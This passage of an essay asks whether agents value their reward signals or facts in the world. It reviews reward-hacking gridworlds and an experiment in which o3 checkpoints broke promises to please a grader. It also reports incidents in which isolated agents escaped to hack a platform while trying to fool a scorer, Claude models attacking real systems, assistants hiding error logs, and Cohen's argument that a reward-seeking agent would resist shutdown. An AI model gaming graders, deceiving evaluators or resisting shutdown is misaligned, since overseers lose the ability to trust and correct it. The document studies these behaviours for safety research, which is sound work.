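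This is a better way to discover goals than asking people what they would do in a tank. But "perception" in Powers's theory could mean either the raw signal, such as the pattern of light on the retina, or the state of affairs as the person perceives it, such as the knot being over the dot. Powers held that perceptions are signals in the brain, but that the brain builds them in layers. The lower layers represent things like brightness and shape, and the higher ones represent relationships, plans and principles such as honesty, so a person who keeps herself honest isn't controlling any particular pattern of light.

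The rubber-band experiment can't show which kind of perception the person is controlling. The experimenter measures the distance between the knot and the dot, which is a fact about the table. As long as the person sees correctly, the same actions keep that distance small and keep its appearance constant.

In 1998 the neuroscientists Pierre Fourneret and Marc Jeannerod asked people to draw a straight line with a hand they couldn't see, while they watched the line on a screen. A computer tilted the displayed line by up to 10 degrees. People moved their hands at an angle to make the displayed line look straight, and were mostly unaware of doing it. This supports Powers's claim that people adjust their actions to what they perceive. But it doesn't show that they valued a line that looked straight rather than a line that was straight, because they didn't know about the tilt. In the same way, a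 robot that wants only stamps will accept a photograph of a stamp if it doesn't know that it is a photograph.

A pilot who knows her altimeter is wrong is a better test. Suppose she wants to fly at 5,000 feet and the altimeter reads 200 feet too high. She will fly with the needle at 5,200. If she were controlling the needle's position for its own sake, she would keep it at 5,000. Powers could say that she is controlling her perception of altitude, which her brain computes from the needle and what she knows about the fault. This is a reasonable description of how she does it. But that perception can also be wrong, and if it is, she will want to correct it. Powers's theory then describes the mechanism that moves her to act, but her goal is still the plane's actual altitude, as she thought.

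People sometimes control something close to the raw signal. In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman worked out that a baseball fielder can reach a fly ball without predicting where it will land, by running so that the tangent of the ball's angle above the horizon rises at a steady rate. Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes found in 1993 that people running to catch a ball adjust their speed in roughly this way. So the test for the controlled variable would correctly identify an optical quantity. But a fielder who wants to win the game wouldn't accept a headset that showed her a ball rising at the right rate, because she controls the image in order to catch the ball. In Powers's terms, a higher level of control sets the reference value for a lower one.

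The last step of the test also means that it can find only goals people can monitor through perception, whether or not they have others. Under that step, a variable counts as controlled only if the person stops controlling it when they can no longer perceive it. Parfit's wish for the stranger's recovery could never pass. Neither could a parent's wish for her children to be well off after her death, since she can buy life insurance but won't be there to correct any errors.

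### Active inference and the dark room

Karl Friston, a British neuroscientist, has developed a more ambitious theory called active inference. In its original form, a brain tries to avoid surprise, where the surprise of an observation $o$ is $-\log P(o)$, a number that is high when the brain's model considers the observation improbable. The brain can't usually calculate this directly. It works instead with a quantity called free energy,

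$$F = -\log P(o) + D\big[Q(s)\,\|\,P(s \mid o)\big].$$

Here $Q(s)$ is what the brain currently believes about the state of the world, and $D$ measures how far this is from what it should believe given the observation. $D$ is never negative, so free energy is never lower than surprise. The brain can reduce free energy by improving its beliefs, which is perception, or by acting to get the observations it expects.

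The obvious objection is the dark-room problem. If people want to avoid surprise, they should find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing surprising happens in one. In a 2012 paper with Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark, Friston answered that surprise depends on what a creature expects. Suppose a man's model gives a probability of 0.95 to being fed at any given time and 0.05 to being hungry. Being fed then has a surprise of about 0.07 bits, and being hungry about 4.3 bits. In the dark room he will soon be hungry all the time, so to avoid surprise he should leave the room to eat.

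This keeps him out of the room, but it changes what "expect" means. A man in a famine may be quite sure he will be hungry tomorrow, so his hunger won't surprise him in the ordinary sense, but he will still look for food. The 0.95 therefore has to work as a preference rather than a prediction, and the theory needs separate probabilities for what he thinks will happen. The philosopher Colin Klein argued in "What Do Predictive Coders Want?" (2018) that this problem is serious for attempts to explain motivation by prediction alone.

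Later versions of active inference do separate the two. They give the agent a distribution $\tilde{P}(o)$ that says how much it prefers each observation, and it chooses the action that maximizes

$$\sum_o P(o \mid h, a)\,\log \tilde{P}(o) \;+\; \text{expected information gain}.$$

The second term gives the agent a reason to explore. This is another reply to the dark-room problem, since an agent can learn little in a dark room. The reply is incomplete, because the agent eventually learns all it can in any place, and then only its preferences guide its choices.

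Without the second term, this is the formula for a percept-valuing agent, with $u(o) = \log \tilde{P}(o)$. So active inference, read literally, describes agents that want observations. This is because researchers defined the preferences over observations, which they don't have to do. Some versions define preferences over the hidden states of the world, and Wei showed that preferences over observations can be converted into a reward on states.

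The theory's simulations don't favor either version. In a standard example, an artificial rat is in a T-shaped maze with food in one arm and a clue to the food's location elsewhere. The rat checks the clue first and then goes to the food. The researchers list "food" as one of the rat's observations, but the word describes something in the world, not a pattern on a retina. The rat observes food only when food is there, so it would take the same path whether it preferred the observation or the food. Experiments in which people play for money on a screen usually have the same limitation, because the screen shows a win when they have won, and the researchers pay them afterwards.

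The researchers could separate the two by putting convincing plastic food in one arm and telling the person which arm it was in. Someone who preferred the sight of food would have no reason to avoid the plastic. A defender of the theory could reply that the person also prefers the taste of food and the feeling of being full, which plastic doesn't provide. But Nozick's machine would provide both, along with every other observation the person prefers, and the defender would then have to explain why most of Weijers's students turned it down. The explanation would be simple if their preferences were over states of the world, because most people don't prefer the state of floating in a tank.

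## Evidence from trained AI systems

Nobody can put a person in Nozick's experience machine, so he and later researchers could only ask people what they would do. Researchers can give a trained AI system a real choice between a signal and the thing it is supposed to indicate, and they can repeat the choice thousands of times, changing one detail at a time. Engineers train these systems with signals, so if learning from signals always produced goals about signals, the systems should choose the signal.

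### Designing the test

Such an experiment, modeled on the photograph offered to the stamp robot, has to meet three conditions. The signal and the fact must favor different options, so that one leads to a higher reading and the other to more stamps. The system must be able to tell that the options differ in this way. It must also be able to obtain either one, because a robot that can't pick up stamps may take the photograph for lack of an alternative.

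What the robot's choice between a sixth stamp and the photograph shows depends on what it believes about the photograph:

| | It takes the photograph | It takes the stamp |
|---|---|---|
| It knows the photograph is fake | Evidence that it values the reading | Evidence that it values stamps |
| It thinks the photograph is ten real stamps | It has a false belief, and could have either goal | Neither goal explains this, so it may be following a habit or a trained rule |

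A robot fooled by the photograph expects it to bring both more stamps and a higher reading, so it will take the photograph whichever of the two it values, and its choice shows only that its belief is wrong.

Experimenters are rarely certain what a system believes. Let $q$ be the probability that a robot that values stamps would mistake the photograph for stamps and take it. If a robot that values its reading would always take the photograph, then seeing the robot take it multiplies the odds in favor of the reading by

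$$\frac{P(\text{photograph} \mid \text{values reading})}{P(\text{photograph} \mid \text{values stamps})} = \frac{1}{q}.$$

The odds rise twentyfold if $q$ is 0.05, but by only a quarter if $q$ is 0.8. Repeating the offer doesn't help much, since a robot that is fooled once will probably be fooled the same way every time.

### Tomatoes and a bucket

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes an early test of this kind. A gridworld is a small simulated board on which an agent moves one square at a time. In one gridworld, the agent waters tomato plants by walking over them, and each plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The agent's reward is the number of plants that look watered. If the agent stands on a certain square, a bucket covers its head and every plant looks watered. A second score, which the agent never sees, counts the plants that are actually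 watered.

Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms for a million steps on each of their gridworlds. Both learned to collect the visible reward quite well, but did badly on the hidden score wherever the two differed. The researchers had expected this, because neither algorithm had a way to do better. They also asked how an agent could know that the bucket wasn't a clever solution, like turning on a sprinkler. An agent could in principle find out by stepping off the square, since the plants would look dry again. But an agent that hadn't learned this would belong in the bottom row of the table.

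Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, on text versions of these gridworlds. In the tomato gridworld, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got an average visible reward of 13.26 but a hidden score of 3.41. Çağatan and Zhao consider this consistent with exploiting the bucket. Another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, scored 5.01 on both, so it apparently gained nothing from the bucket.

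The prompts described the grid and the available moves but withheld the objective, so that models wouldn't imitate safe behavior they had read about. GPT-5-mini may therefore not have known that the plants needed water, let alone that the bucket hid dry ones. It also collected only about a quarter of the visible reward available from staying under the bucket. An agent that understood the bucket and wanted the reward would probably have collected more.

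In another of the gridworlds, the agent can take a shortcut across a square. The visible score deducts 30 points for this only if a supervisor is present, while the hidden score always deducts them. All four models that Çağatan and Zhao tested preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there, which produced a large gap between the visible and hidden scores (28.09 against 13.39 for GPT-5-mini). But an agent pursuing visible reward would have avoided the square when the supervisor was present, so ignorance of the penalty explains the models' choices better than pursuit of visible reward does.

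An agent can also behave well because it misunderstands its environment. One gridworld tests whether an agent will interfere with its own off-switch. Qwen3-235B-Thinking did very well on the hidden score because it mistook the square that shuts agents down for an item to collect. It walked onto the square and, after being shut down, concluded that the item "must have been picked up."

In a boat race, agents could collect reward by stepping back and forth instead of going around the track. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.06 to 21.96, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 48.42 without that instruction. Çağatan and Zhao infer that the missing instructions weren't the main problem, since a capable model can work out the task from the grid. But if a model fails to work out the task, its behavior is weak evidence that it prefers reward to the task.

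Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models directly on the visible reward, which widened the gap between the two scores. They attribute this to a failure of exploration: the models settled on whatever earned reward early and never discovered the better, honest strategy. If so, the wider gap doesn't show that the models rejected the honest strategy.

Roger and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, studied the second condition, whether a system can tell a true measurement from a false one. In their text datasets, several measurements indicate that an outcome occurred, and a detector has to distinguish cases where it did from cases where the measurements are positive only because of tampering. Success would show that a system can learn the difference between the measurement and the fact, but not which one an agent would choose. They list training an agent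 to act in such settings as future work.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) proves that tampering beats honest work if tampering always produces the maximum reward and honest work can't. Like Ring and Orseau's argument about their reinforcement-learning agent, the proof assumes that the agent optimizes only the reward it observes. Experiments are still needed to find out whether a trained model does.

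### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) came closer to meeting all three conditions. When companies train language models by reinforcement learning, a program called a grader often scores the outputs. As long as the grader rewards the intended behavior, a model that does what its developers intend will behave the same as one that does whatever the grader rewards.

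Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models to believe that the grader and OpenAI's leadership favored opposite behavior. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, saying that the grader rewards one kind of behavior and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite. They trained another copy on documents that swapped these preferences. The documents never showed an AI acting on the preferences, so that the models couldn't simply imitate what they read.

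The second party was necessary because the preliminary experiments were ambiguous. When a model learned only that one party preferred a certain style of code, it often inferred that others did too. A model that adopted the grader's preferred style might therefore have been trying to please its users.

The main test involved honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, and then had to choose between keeping its promise and finishing its task. Højmark and colleagues used saved copies, called checkpoints, from the training of OpenAI's o3. These came from a run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often they broke the promise:

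| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The early checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise were about twice as high when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, while the late checkpoint's were about 68 times as high. The late checkpoint was also much more sensitive than the early one to its beliefs about the grader in a task that tempted it to falsify a report.

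The researchers repeated the comparison with trivial choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. As training progressed, the model increasingly followed the grader over users, leadership and an invented European law. Its choices between those other parties changed comparatively little. Training had therefore made the model more responsive to graders in particular, rather than to anyone with a stated preference.

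To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to three models they had trained, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please leadership. The method identified the right party in most cases, although the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They also tested two models whose training by Redwood Research had led them to cheat on coding tests. Cheating went with a rise in how far the model's style followed the grader, from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model but only from 2 to 15 in the other.

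The late checkpoint could have kept its promise, and in at least one transcript it recalled that leadership wanted honesty and then broke the promise. This is good evidence that the grader's preference influenced the checkpoint more than the developers' preference did. But the evidence comes from a single training run, and the invented documents may have changed the model in unintended ways. The experiment also doesn't show whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further training that would change it.

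It also doesn't show that the model values a percept. A language model usually doesn't receive its reward as an input. The training program uses the score to adjust the model after the model answers. In these tests the model acted on a belief about a grader it couldn't observe. If it wanted the grader's approval, it wanted something outside itself, though not what its developers wanted.

Højmark and colleagues avoided simply telling each model what the grader preferred, because models often recognize such a setup as a test. One model wrote that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Someone who recorded only its choice would conclude that it cared about users. The top right cell of the table has the same problem, since a robot that wants approval might turn down the photograph because it thinks the experimenter would approve.

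What models write about their reasons doesn't always show when they are acting to satisfy a grader. In tests by Højmark and colleagues, the o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%.

### What networks represent

A system can choose a fact over its signal only if it can represent the difference between the two. Researchers have found that networks trained on signals represent things they haven't perceived.

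Bush and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned from reward, without being given a model of the game, to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read information from the network's internal activity. For each square on the board, the probes could predict the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The network had not yet perceived these events, because they were still in the future. When the researchers altered this activity to represent a different plan, the network often carried out that plan.

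Richens and colleagues (2025), in *General Agents Contain World Models*, proved more generally that if an agent can reliably achieve a wide enough range of goals that take many steps, it must have learned to predict how its environment responds to its actions. Someone could recover these predictions from the agent's choices alone, and more accurately if the agent can handle longer goals. The proof doesn't apply to agents that look only one step ahead. It also assumes that the agent can see the whole state of its environment, so it doesn't show that agents must represent hidden things.

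An agent can represent something without valuing it. The robot that wants a high reading still needs to represent its stamps, because stamps ordinarily raise the reading. It may need to understand the sensor even better than the other robot does, to know that the photograph will also raise the reading. Hibbard's two agents had the same model of the world, though one was scored on a variable and the other on what it saw.

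Changing a representation and watching the behavior change is stronger evidence of what a system values, but it isn't conclusive either. Altering a driver's map would change her route, even though she doesn't value the map. Højmark and colleagues mention a similar result for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, in which suppressing the model's representation of a grader changed its behavior and lowered its training reward. The representation therefore influences what the model does. To find out what the model values, we would have to see what it does when its representations of the signal and the fact would lead to different actions.

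A model may also fail to act on what it knows. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, tested language models in text-based gridworlds. They estimated each model's beliefs from probes and from its answers to questions, then compared those beliefs with its actions. The models often represented the relevant facts, and the values of their options, more reliably than they acted on them. When the researchers transplanted the beginning of a model's written reasoning from one decision to another, its action tended to follow the transplanted reasoning. So a model that knows the bucket is a trick and stands under it anyway may be failing to use what it knows.

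Models can also be drawn to things unrelated to the signal or the task. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a maze containing a key but no door for it to open. Models did slightly worse in this maze than in one where they needed the key, although its task was simpler. The paper conjectures that they had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

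Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goals objectively from behavior or with probes. If a mouse runs toward cheese, its goal might be that piece of cheese, any cheese or relief from hunger, and one can always describe the goal in finer detail. This is a good reason not to expect an experiment to identify an agent's goal exactly, but the photograph test only has to compare two goals that predict different choices. A robot that knowingly turns down photographs may want stamps or any small pieces of perforated paper, but its refusal still counts against the hypothesis that it wants a high reading.

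### Agents that investigated their scorer

In July 2026, during OpenAI's tests of AI agents on cybersecurity tasks, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate. About 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, examined why in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

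METR's investigators used AI tools to label the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. The tools found that 97 wanted information about the program that would score them, 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 wanted to help other agents. Learning about the scorer was the main motive for about 60. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully and thought the main motives were often hard to tell apart.

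The agents may have been pursuing a passing score, pursuing the task as they understood it, or acting from a false belief.

The agents' written reasoning supports the first reading. Within hours, they could produce the correct answer to any of their tasks without solving it. They thought the scorer would check how they got the answer, so they spent days looking for ways to make it accept a false success. They often wrote that this wasn't what they were supposed to be doing. METR found no case of an agent deciding that cheating was an intended part of the task, which counts against the second reading. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, notes that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They were mostly trying to fool the automated scorer.

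The agents kept working after they had answers that would have passed, because they falsely believed that OpenAI's scorer checked how they got them. That belief doesn't explain why they wanted to pass without solving the task.

The incident still falls short of a good test, because many of the agents had accidentally been given tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. Their behavior shows that they would rather cheat than report that the task was impossible, but not that they would have preferred a false pass to a real solution.

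Some agents also risked or gave up their own chance of passing in order to gather information for the others. In METR's paraphrase, one reasoned that it wouldn't see the results after its run ended but that producing them would be altruistic. An agent that valued only its own percepts, or only its own score, would have had no reason to do this. The sacrifice may have been small, since several of these agents thought they had already ruined their chances. Another agent called off a similar experiment because it might have kept it from passing. Taken at face value, the agents' reasoning suggests a mixture of goals, some of which concerned events that the agents would never observe.

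### Models that discounted signs of reality

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a study in September 2026 of four incidents in which Claude broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. In a July report on three of the incidents, Anthropic had said that the models treated real systems as part of the exercise because they falsely believed everything was simulated. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

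The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later showed the evidence from the incident, one piece at a time, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly treated the evidence as a sign of the real internet only three times, or in about 1% of cases.

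Anthropic then reran the model from several points in the incident, changing the evidence it saw. At the point where it was about to commit to a harmful plan, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 11% of runs, rising to 88% when the signs of reality were stronger. It still went ahead in about 45% of runs. If it had gone ahead mainly because it believed nothing was real, making it doubt that belief should have lowered that share more.

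However, when Anthropic added a clear statement that the target was on the public internet, the model never continued with its original plan, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. This change gives the false-belief reading some support. A model that writes that a target might be real may still think it probably isn't.

Anthropic's interpretation is closest to the view that the models were pursuing the task. It concluded that they reasoned with a bias toward continuing and were reckless about possible harm, and it found no goals beyond the assigned exercise. Mythos 5 also seemed to continue partly because it had already started. A reminder about which systems it was allowed to touch stopped it immediately in 90% of runs when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

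The evidence from the other models is mixed. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, which is consistent with it pursuing the task as it understood it. An internal research model decided, after many tests, that it was on a copy of the entire internet. It stopped as soon as it realized that this was wrong, which suggests that it had been acting on a false belief. But it carried on in most of Anthropic's reruns, so its stopping may have been chance.

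These incidents provide little evidence about whether the models were pursuing a score. The exercises asked them to retrieve secret information that also served as proof of success, so the sign of success always coincided with actual success. Mythos 5's response to the unambiguous statement is evidence against its wanting only that proof, which would have been the same whether the target was real or simulated. But a model that wanted approval might also have stopped if it expected someone to disapprove of attacking a real company.

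### Comparing the experiments and the incidents

In Højmark and colleagues' experiment, the late o3 checkpoint acted on what it believed a grader wanted. METR found that the agents in the July incident tried to satisfy a scorer they had only imagined. In both cases, the systems' beliefs about scoring explain their behavior better than the actual scoring does. This makes the score reading of the July incident more plausible, although most of the agents ran on a different OpenAI model, and their impossible tasks may have encouraged them to cheat.

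The experiment seems to conflict with Anthropic's reruns. New beliefs about the grader greatly changed the o3 checkpoint's behavior, while stronger signs of reality changed what Mythos 5 wrote but hardly affected what it did. One explanation is that training on thousands of documents changes a model's beliefs more thoroughly than editing a few lines of its evidence. Another is Okcu and colleagues' gap between belief and action, in which a model registers a fact but doesn't use it. The two facts may also have mattered differently to the models. Knowing the grader's preferences would help the o3 checkpoint if it wanted the grader's approval, but knowing that the target was real would be less useful to Mythos 5 if it mainly wanted to finish its exercise.

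Researchers could test the first explanation by using Højmark and colleagues' method to change a model's belief about whether its surroundings are real. The most useful follow-up to the July incident would be to give similar agents tasks they can solve, along with an equally easy way to get a pass they know is false.

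## Mistakes the argument causes in reasoning about AI

Among people who think that agents can value only their own signals, some expect every capable AI system to cheat, some give up on building one that doesn't, and some find the cheating reassuring. Others see that an AI could have goals about the world but underestimate how hard it is to give it those goals.

### "Every capable AI will wirehead"

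The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach joked on Twitter that a superintelligent AI won't bother with any task that is harder than hacking its reward function. *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, a post on the blog kottke.org, records the joke, which Bach named after the idle hero of *The Big Lebowski*.

The "theorem" wrongly implies that hacking is an easier way of doing the same task. Difficulty matters only when an agent is comparing ways of getting what it wants, and raising the stamp robot's counter, though very easy, gets the robot no stamps.

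Yampolskiy (2014), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, quotes several researchers who gave this kind of answer. Steve Omohundro's example is a chess machine whose goal is to win games and which keeps a tally of its wins. As long as its model represents chess and winning correctly, it leaves the tally alone because changing it would not win any games. *The Lebowski Theorem*, a forum post that sets out both sides, gives the rejoinder that if the designers defined winning as whatever raises the tally, the machine has no reason to replace their definition with a better one. That is true, but such a machine wireheads because of its goal, not because it is clever.

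Yampolskiy himself doubts that clever agents will reliably refuse harmful changes to themselves. He points out that a machine that judged 99% of possible changes correctly, but made trillions of decisions a second, would go wrong almost at once. This gives us more reason to doubt that an agent's goals will stay the same than to expect wireheading, because some of the errors would be rejections of useful changes, and a harmful error could leave the agent with any goal at all. A cautious agent could also refuse every change whose effects it couldn't predict.

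He also suggests that an agent that fully understood its own design would realize that its overall aim was to fulfill goals in general, and might then switch to an easier goal. But an agent judges such a switch by its current goal, as in Hibbard's refusal to become an addict, and switching to an easier goal would not get the stamp robot more stamps.

Some systems have replaced their goal with an easier one. In the late 1970s Douglas Lenat wrote Eurisko, a program that could revise its own rules for judging its work. He would leave it running overnight and sometimes find that it had shut itself off by morning. It had started to value making no errors as highly as making discoveries, and a program that does nothing makes no errors. An agent that judged this change by its existing standards would have counted a night without discoveries as a loss.

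Capability doesn't determine whether an agent wireheads. Greater capability makes an agent better at producing its signal directly if it values the signal, but if it values something else, it becomes better at seeing that doing so wouldn't achieve what it values. Tomasik (2014) thinks many agents may avoid wireheading, either because they aren't smart enough to know how or because they are smart enough to see that it wouldn't serve their goals. He calls this speculative and says experience with real AI systems may prove it wrong.

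### "Nobody can build an AI that cares about the world"

Yampolskiy describes a belief that any machine able to understand and change itself would manufacture its own reward and do nothing useful. If so, nobody would have a reason to pay for such machines. One might similarly conclude that research on giving AI systems goals about the world is pointless, because any such goal would turn out to be about signals.

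Michael Cohen gives a better reason for pessimism in his interview on Hear This Idea. When a host asks why designers can't just tell an AI to make the world better, Cohen replies that the AI then has its actions, its observations and a sentence, but nobody knows how to turn these into a program that chooses actions as the designers intended. He says he hasn't seen a convincing proposal, but that this is different from saying it's impossible. People who rely on the argument from access overlook that difference.

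Designers can already define a chess program's goal in terms of positions on the board, because they give the program the rules, including what counts as a win. Suppose they then put the program in a robot that sees a real board through a camera. The robot gets only images, but the designers can have it infer the position from them and leave its goal unchanged. If someone's sleeve hides a knight, the robot will still take the knight into account.

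Giving a robot a goal about the real world is hard because, as Cohen says, nobody has a program for the world as they do for chess. A designer who wants a robot to value stamps has to specify which arrangements of matter contain stamps, in terms the robot's model can use. This may prove too hard, but not because of how many sensors are between the robot and the world.

The mistake can also lead people to choose worse safety methods. Someone who thinks all goals are about signals will try to secure the signals, for example by guarding the reward button. Arbital argues that goals that are simple functions of an agent's inputs stop working as a safety method once the agent has enough other ways to produce those inputs. If that is right, people who rule out goals about the world are left with a method that works only on weak systems.

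### "An AI that values its signals would be harmless"

Some people find wireheading comforting. *The Lebowski Theorem* describes an AI tasked with maximizing the number of smiles. It could convert the solar system into tiny smiling faces, but it would be quicker and less risky to make its cameras transmit pictures of smiles, or to set its smile counter to the maximum. The AI would then presumably be satisfied and leave everyone else alone.

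An agent with a perfect signal may still want that signal to last, and then, as Cohen argues, it has to keep people from switching it off. It is therefore a mistake to assume that such an agent has nothing left to do.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 each day until someone switches it off. It can start faking its reward today, with a 1% chance of being switched off each day, for an expected total of

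$$1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \ldots = 100.$$

Or it can first spend 30 days, at the same risk and with no reward, securing its sensor and its power supply. After that, the daily risk is only 0.01%, and the expected total is

$$0.99^{30} \times 10{,}000 \approx 7{,}400.$$

The agent will secure its sensor first, and there is no obvious point at which it would stop. One of Cohen's hosts asks whether the agent could seal itself in with its pieces of paper, and Cohen answers, "But what if a comet comes?" If the agent can reduce its chance of losing the reward from one in a million to one in ten million, it will do so, however much energy that takes. People feel that spending energy is bad, but Cohen says it is unclear how to build that feeling into an agent. He also doubts that several such agents would keep one another in check, since a defense against comets would protect all of their rewards.

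*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, describes Omohundro's more general argument that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would, by default, have reasons to acquire computing power and other resources. Even harmless goals could therefore have harmful side effects. Benson-Tilsen and Soares find such arguments compelling but note that they are mostly philosophical. The reasoning applies equally to an agent that values stamps and wants to protect them from comets.

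Some agents that value only their percepts might be harmless. If the agent in the example counted each day's reward half as much as the previous day's, faking its reward at once would be worth about 2, and securing the sensor first would be worth about a billionth, so it would start faking immediately. Cohen agrees that an agent that cares only about its next few rewards shouldn't try to take over the world. An agent might also break itself by accident or be too weak to resist its owners. But these agents would be harmless because they lack patience or power, and an agent that values only its percepts can be both patient and powerful.

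### "Training on signals will produce goals about the world"

The failure of the argument from access shows only that a robot could want ship stamps. A reader who accepts this might mistakenly infer that a robot trained with rewards for ship stamps will end up wanting them.

This optimism comes partly from a sound point about training. Cohen's host summarizes some forum posts that describe training an AI as more like breeding dogs than giving a dog treats. The breeder picks the best of ten puppies, and the dogs never find out that anyone was selecting them, so they have no reason to care about the breeder's scores. But that doesn't mean they care about what the breeder wanted. Someone who breeds dogs to fetch birds may get dogs that like running, or carrying soft things in their mouths.

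A commenter on *The Lebowski Theorem* expects that an AI trained to win at chess would acquire some goal loosely correlated with its reward, and might fill the universe with tiny chess sets or with computers simulating the last move of a game. Both goals are about the world rather than the AI's reward, but nobody would want an AI to have them. So evidence that an AI doesn't care about its reward is not evidence that it has the goal its designers intended.

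The same post gives an objection from a defender of the Lebowski theorem, who overlooks that a machine may understand an instruction perfectly well without wanting to follow it. Critics of the theorem say that a chess machine will understand winning well enough to reject fake wins, but also that it is very hard to make an AI want what people want. The defender finds these claims inconsistent, because a machine that really understood winning could also understand an instruction not to hurt anyone. But the machine only has to want something a fake win doesn't provide in order to reject it.

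Training can rule out a goal if that goal would have led to different behavior during training, so designers can make progress by creating situations where the signal and the fact differ and basing the reward on the fact. By contrast, a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training made the model more responsive to whatever it believed a grader wanted. Even with better training, designers can base the reward on the fact only when they know what it is, and the people who judge an AI's work often see only part of that work.

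### "An AI should optimize what people see"

People judge outcomes by what they can observe, but an AI that makes their observations as good as possible may not serve them. John Wentworth gives an example in *The Pointers Problem*. An AI that wants to learn someone's values shows him pictures of possible worlds and asks him to rank them. One world contains a genocide that doesn't appear in the pictures, so he ranks it as highly as a similar world without one. He ranks other worlds low because their pictures include news reports of mass graves, and the AI may conclude that he wants mass killings to stay out of the news.

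Suppose a person ranks pictures of possible worlds, and an AI concludes that he cares about the pictures. The AI is mistaken, because he was using them as evidence about the worlds. The AI could instead describe its possible actions and have him rank those. Wentworth's objection to this is that people can't work out all the effects of an AI's actions, and that some actions may not fit into their understanding of the world at all, as genetic engineering wouldn't have fitted into a premodern thinker's.

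Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this common method, people compare examples of an AI's behavior, and the developers train the AI to do what people prefer. Let $G(s)$ be the value that an evaluator places on a sequence of events $s$, and let $O(s)$ be what she sees of it. $B(s' \mid o)$ is the probability she gives to $s'$ after seeing $o$. She can judge $s$ only by the value she expects it to have,

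$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\,G(s').$$

If the developers treat her judgments as judgments of $s$ itself, training favors the AI whose behavior looks best to her, which is the one with the highest average $G_{\text{obs}}$.

In one of their examples, an assistant installs software, and the evaluator reads a log. The assistant can hide error messages. When the log contains no message about the installation, she can't tell whether the assistant never tried or tried, failed and hid the error. Suppose that she values a success at 6, a failure that she knows about at −5, a hidden failure at −6, and no attempt at 0. Half of all attempts succeed. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that a silent log conceals a failure, she values a silent log at −0.6. (The numbers are invented.) The assistant's options then compare as follows:

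| What the assistant does | Average real value | Average apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0 | 2.7 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −0.6 |

Training on her feedback produces an assistant that hides errors. With these numbers, the assistant would do better by showing errors only if she were more than 83% sure that silence meant a hidden failure.

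If she had wanted only a clean log, hiding the errors would have been good service. It's a failure because she wanted working software.

Lang and colleagues prove a general result about such failures when the events determine what the evaluator sees. Let $J$ be the average real value of an AI's behavior and $J_{\text{obs}}$ its average apparent value. Let $E^+$ be the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates it, and $E^-$ the average amount by which she underestimates it. Then

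$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^+ - E^-.$$

Suppose that training produces behavior that looks better to an evaluator than the best behavior but is really worse. Then she must either overestimate the trained behavior more than the best behavior or underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation, and hiding errors is an example. They call the second overjustification. An example is a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard he worked and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

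Lang and colleagues show that correcting for what the evaluator can't see may not be enough to recover her values, even if developers know exactly what she believes when she sees each log. A successful installation produces the same message whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors. If she thinks both settings are equally likely, her feedback reveals only the average of the values she places on success with and without hiding. An average of 6 could mean that she values both at 6, or that she values success at 10 with hiding and 2 without. An AI that inferred the second pair of values would hide errors. In four small tests with a simulated evaluator, ordinary training never found the best behavior. A version that took the evaluator's beliefs into account found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck.

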